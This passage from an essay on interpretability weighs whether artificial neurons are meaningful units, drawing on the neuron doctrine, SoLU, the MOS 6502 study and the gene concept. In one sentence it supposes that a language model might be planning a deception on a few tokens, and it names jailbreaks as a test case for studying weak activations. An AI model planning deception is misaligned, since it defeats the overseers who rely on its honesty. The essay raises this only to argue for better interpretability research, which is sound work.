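| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lowest of these shares is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported. Part of the difference comes from which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together instead reduces the share needed to 12%.

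These measurements are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function. But they are evidence against the idea that sparsity will make large models easy to read, since a person can't go through 286,000 neurons for a single token. Arora and colleagues' circuits were much smaller because they only explained the choice between two verbs, not everything the model predicts.

### What changed after 2023

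In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 for interpretability, and GPT-4 explained most GPT-2 neurons poorly. The models, the tools and the definition of a neuron having "one job" have since changed.

The results depend heavily on which model is studied. Bricken and colleagues had studied a layer of only 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A layer that small is hardly large enough to have a separate neuron for each of these. Arora and colleagues suspect that newer designs, particularly those that use experts, favour sparsity. The retrained InceptionV1 is the clearest example of the model affecting the results, because only the architecture was different.

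Experts complicate the comparison because their neurons only receive the tokens that the router sends them. inneratom-ai found in two models that this sorting accounts for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens. The selectivity is still real, since the router is part of the model, but it doesn't come from the neurons alone. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

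Better tools also corrected some mistaken findings that a neuron had several unrelated functions. An early version of Cammarata's tool made this mistake with the *Titanic* neuron because it analyzed only the words before each activation. The next word was often "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict.

The standard for saying that a neuron has one job has become looser. Bricken and colleagues' rater saw examples from a neuron's whole range of activations, while the 2026 studies mostly look at the strong ones. Cammarata counts related things as one job, and Shone and Dunlap count jobs by outputs. The choice of activations can change the result even when the model stays the same. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's study, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when it used the whole range.

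So part of the improvement is real and part comes from asking an easier question. The published figures do not separate the two, but a blind rating of old and new models by the same rules would. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Waldeyer's claims and Goodfire's

Waldeyer's 1891 concept of the neuron combined several claims, so evidence that neurons were separate cells also seemed to support the untested claim about their function. The 2026 view that neurons are the unit of a language model also combines several claims, and each can be false even if the others are true.

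| Claim | Main evidence | How it can fail separately |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons matter at a time | Removing the weakest 92.2% costs little | The few may have no clear meaning |
| Each neuron has few causal roles | Most neurons have one dominant mode | Some roles may belong to combinations, as with "red" |
| A short description predicts the neuron | Descriptions pass detection and simulation tests | A good description of the inputs can miss the effect, as with "John" |

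The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' models were not cleanly interpretable even when only one was active at a time. Later tests of GPT-4's explanations also found that a neuron with a clear description may have little effect on the output.

Tigges and colleagues were more careful than Waldeyer because they named the separate ways the idea could fail and tested each one. The slogan "already clean" does not distinguish among them. inneratom-ai denies in its title that models are clean, but its measurements concern only the first claim, and Cammarata's 90% figure mainly concerns the second and third.

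### Weak activations and dendritic spines

Researchers who set weak activations aside are judging them to be noise, as Golgi and Kölliker did with dendritic spines. They have better grounds than Golgi did, because Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations and measured the effect, which Golgi could not do with spines. But a small average effect can include a large effect on a few tokens. The loss would also rise by 2.9% if it doubled on 2.9% of typical tokens and stayed the same on all the others. The average would not show whether those were the tokens on which the model was planning a deception.

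Some weak activations seem to matter. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, which suggests that keeping only the strongest activations had removed something the model needed. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations, but their informal impression is that weak ones can be at least as interpretable.

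Researchers could test weak activations much as Cajal tested the spines. They could check whether a neuron's weak responses recur on the same kinds of text, and then remove only those responses on the jailbreaks and unfamiliar patterns that testingthewaters lists, since an average over ordinary text is least informative about those inputs.

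## How far the comparison with the neuron doctrine holds

Cajal's work on dendritic spines can suggest a test for weak activations, but we can't use it to predict the result. Even so, several groups have used the history of brain research to advise people who study artificial networks. Their advice is useful only to the extent that the two fields are alike, and the differences affect some lessons much more than others.

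### Advice from neuroscience

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest proposal. It starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for understanding a system that processes information. At the level of computation, a cash register adds numbers. At the level of the algorithm, it adds the last digits first and carries. At the level of implementation, it does this with gears or with silicon. For a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, the first level covers which sentences it completes correctly, the second covers the steps it takes, and the third covers the neurons involved.

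He and colleagues recommend that each study state its level of analysis, and that researchers describe a behaviour carefully before looking for the parts that produce it. Anyone looking for a deception circuit, for example, should first define deception in a language model and measure when it occurs. They think most interpretability research has started with implementation instead. Barlow, a leading advocate of explaining perception through single neurons, made a similar point in 1961 when he wrote that a wing would be a mystery to someone who didn't know that birds fly.

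This is sensible, but it doesn't determine which unit to use. The levels also depend on how one describes the task. Some image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. One can say that these networks share our goal and use a different algorithm, or that their goal is to recognise textures. He and colleagues accept that both descriptions can be reasonable.

They saw the learned features of 2023 as a repeat of neuroscientists' move from single neurons to populations. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons, so the order in which neuroscientists changed units is a poor guide to what interpretability researchers will settle on. They also draw a more useful lesson from neuroscience. Even in small neural circuits, many different patterns of connection can produce the same function, and a single circuit can do different things depending on the chemicals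 around it. A circuit that explains one network's behaviour on one kind of text may therefore not explain the same behaviour elsewhere.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. When a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, they should check whether the computation is also present in the wider population, and when a population seems to explain it, whether a few neurons would be enough.

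They also want experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations, and they give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex are active. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either side can hold the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown. This lesson applies well to neural networks because it concerns how to reason about parts that can stand in for each other, whatever they are made of.

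### Known boundaries and full access

Cajal had to find out where one nerve cell ends and the next begins, a question that electron microscopes answered in the 1950s. Interpretability researchers don't face this question, because a network's design specifies where each artificial neuron begins and ends. Cajal's success is therefore no evidence that we should read networks neuron by neuron. Barlow's question, whether a single neuron stands for something we can describe, remains open. McGuire similarly puts Cajal's version of the neuron doctrine among those that are mainly about structure, and connects Barlow's with sensation and perception.

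The history of glia, whose activity physiologists' electrodes largely missed, also applies only partly to neural networks. A network has no undiscovered kinds of parts, because its code lists them all. Researchers can still neglect parts they know about, as they do when they hold attention fixed in attribution graphs.

Before the electron microscope, no instrument could resolve the gap between two nerve cells. Interpretability researchers can already read every activation, set it to any value, and repeat a run exactly, whereas real neurons can respond differently when an experiment is repeated. The researchers still disagree, partly because they want different things from a unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that people often treat dividing a network into units as a purely empirical task, although the division may rest on unexamined assumptions about what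 makes a good explanation. Two people could agree on every measurement of the neuron that adds "John" and still disagree about whether it has a single function.

Researchers also can't test every group of neurons, even with full access to the network. The Transmitter's *Trading places* mentions several pessimistic results about the complexity of finding circuits with the methods of neuroscience. In practice researchers rely on estimates, and a better estimate can change the answer. Arora and colleagues closed the last of the gap between neurons and learned features by estimating each unit's effect differently. Technique therefore still matters, as it did when Cajal changed Golgi's staining method, even though every part of the network is visible.

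### Networks designed to suit a unit

Anatomists have to take the brain as they find it, but engineers can redesign a network to make its neurons easier to read. One attempt was by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the usual non-linear step in the MLP layers of language models with one they called SoLU:

*SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)*

Softmax turns a layer's totals into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of that going to the largest totals. Multiplying each total by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones. Totals of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature that puts 1 on each of four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one that puts 4 on a single neuron hardly changes. This creates an incentive during training to give a feature its own neuron.

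By itself, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it removed this penalty. The researchers then rated 600 neurons from models of five sizes, without knowing which neurons came from SoLU models. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at texts that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

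In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. In a 16-layer model with the normalisation step but not SoLU, the share was about halfway between those of the SoLU model and the model with neither, so SoLU accounted for only part of the gain.

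The normalisation step may also have undone part of SoLU's intended effect. Normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's values and rescales them to a standard size. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as 1, −1, 1 and −1. SoLU shrinks these values to about 0.44, −0.06, 0.44 and −0.06, and normalisation turns them back into 1, −1, 1 and −1. The rest of the network receives the feature at full strength, but the raters looked at the neurons' values before normalisation, when the feature was faint. One neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" had many more unrelated weak activations after normalisation than before.

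Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to read but hidden others. They later lost confidence in their measure too, because it covered only strong activations, and researchers can design a network in which only those are clean.

Whether artificial neurons have single meanings depends partly on how engineers build and train the network, as the retrained InceptionV1 suggests. This is probably the largest difference from Cajal's situation, since the cells he studied were separate however he stained them. Electron microscopy gave one answer for nearly all nervous systems, but we should not expect one answer for all artificial networks. And if engineers select designs by testing for readability, some designs may pass because the features that are hard to interpret have moved to parts of the network that the test doesn't cover.

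### A microprocessor with known parts

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether a method has found the right parts of a brain, because nobody knows what the right parts are. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying their field's methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and other early home computers. Other researchers had already mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three video games as its behaviours.

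| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types | The transistors are all physically of one type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for only one game | They do general jobs, such as helping to add |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few were strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
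| Measure correlations | Weak between pairs, strong across many transistors, as in brains | The interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity in a region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Some real influences, but one missed in the game *Pitfall* | The missed influence exists |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little of the computation |

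Most of these results are accurate as measurements, but the second result does not show that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Engineers explain the chip in terms of parts of intermediate size, such as adders, which sum binary digits, and registers, which store them. None of the methods revealed this organisation.

A computer chip shows why Cajal's claim doesn't imply Barlow's. Transistors are separate parts with known boundaries, but it is usually a mistake to ask what a single one means. This does little to support Golgi's view, because an adder consists of particular transistors with particular connections, not a diffuse network.

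Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers do this with artificial data, as Korznikov and colleagues did for autoencoders. The microprocessor is a harder test, because nobody built it to match the methods. Data made from sparse directions can test whether an autoencoder finds them, but not whether a language model is made of them.

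A method that fails on the chip might still work on a brain or a language model. People designed the chip in modules with little redundancy, and disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. A language model can lose most of its weakly active neurons and hardly get worse. The games were also poor experiments, since Jonas and Kording simulated only their startup, which involves many functions at once. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation, such as addition. Interpretability researchers can come closer to testing one operation at a time, for example with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is plural.

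### One case, told mostly by the winners

Even a good comparison with the neuron doctrine draws on only one case. Cajal's side won, and its version of events has been influential, although it is unfair to Golgi in places. In the simple version, a careful observer defeats a stubborn theorist, and anyone in today's dispute can identify with the observer. Someone who favours neurons can say that the separate cell proved to be the right unit, while someone who favours learned features can say that Cajal won by finding structure that cruder methods had missed.

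*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead compares the field with twentieth-century psychology, which moved from studying only behaviour to studying mental representations. The main distinction it proposes is between what a network represents and which algorithms it runs. Researchers can study either in terms of neurons or learned features.

The two fields have also influenced each other. Hu and colleagues find that research on image networks followed a "remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience, from selective neurons to doubts about what selectivity explains. But interpretability researchers borrowed tuning curves and ablation from neuroscience, so it is not surprising that they met the same problems. Neuroscientists now borrow from interpretability as well. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a way to break the mixed responses of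 real neurons into interpretable components as an answer to a challenge that both fields face.

Interpretability's own failure with saliency maps may be more instructive than Cajal's success. These maps, which Morcos and Leavitt describe, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many of them hardly changed when researchers gave the network new random weights, and they often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Edges stand out to people, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the network.

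### The gene

The gene's history as a unit differs from the neuron's. Early geneticists inferred genes from breeding. If two tall pea plants each carry one "tall" and one "short" version of a gene, about a quarter of their offspring will be short, and one can predict this without knowing what a gene is made of. Molecular biologists later identified genes with stretches of DNA, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* (2004), geneticists have never had a generally accepted definition of the gene. Orgogozo (2016) recounts two days of heated discussion in 2006 in which 25 scientists tried to agree on one.

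Griffiths and Stotz (2006), in *Genes in the postgenomic era*, distinguish three concepts of the gene that biologists use. The "instrumental" gene is used in breeding experiments and population genetics. The "nominal" gene is a labelled stretch of DNA, which lets biologists be sure they are discussing the same thing. The "postgenomic" gene concerns the information that specifies a product. It became distinct from the labelled stretch because, for example, a cell can cut and join copies of one stretch in several ways to make different proteins. According to *Four conclusions* (2013), these concepts have accumulated, and the older ones are still in use.

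In *The many faces of the gene*, Griffiths and Neumann-Held (1999) argue that biology may not need a single definition of "gene", as long as people distinguish the concepts and use each where it applies. Interpretability researchers could likewise make progress without choosing one definition of "feature", as long as they don't treat evidence about a dictionary entry as evidence about the network's own parts.

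The gene's vagueness did little harm, partly because the concept made predictions that anyone could check by counting plants. Interpretability has some results like this, such as changing "Austin" to "Sacramento" by swapping features, but far fewer. McGuire asks whether a theory like the neuron doctrine can usefully organise research without explaining or predicting much. The gene is not a test of this, because the concept did explain and predict a lot. Neurofibrils are a reason for doubt, because some anatomists also organised their work around them and were misled.
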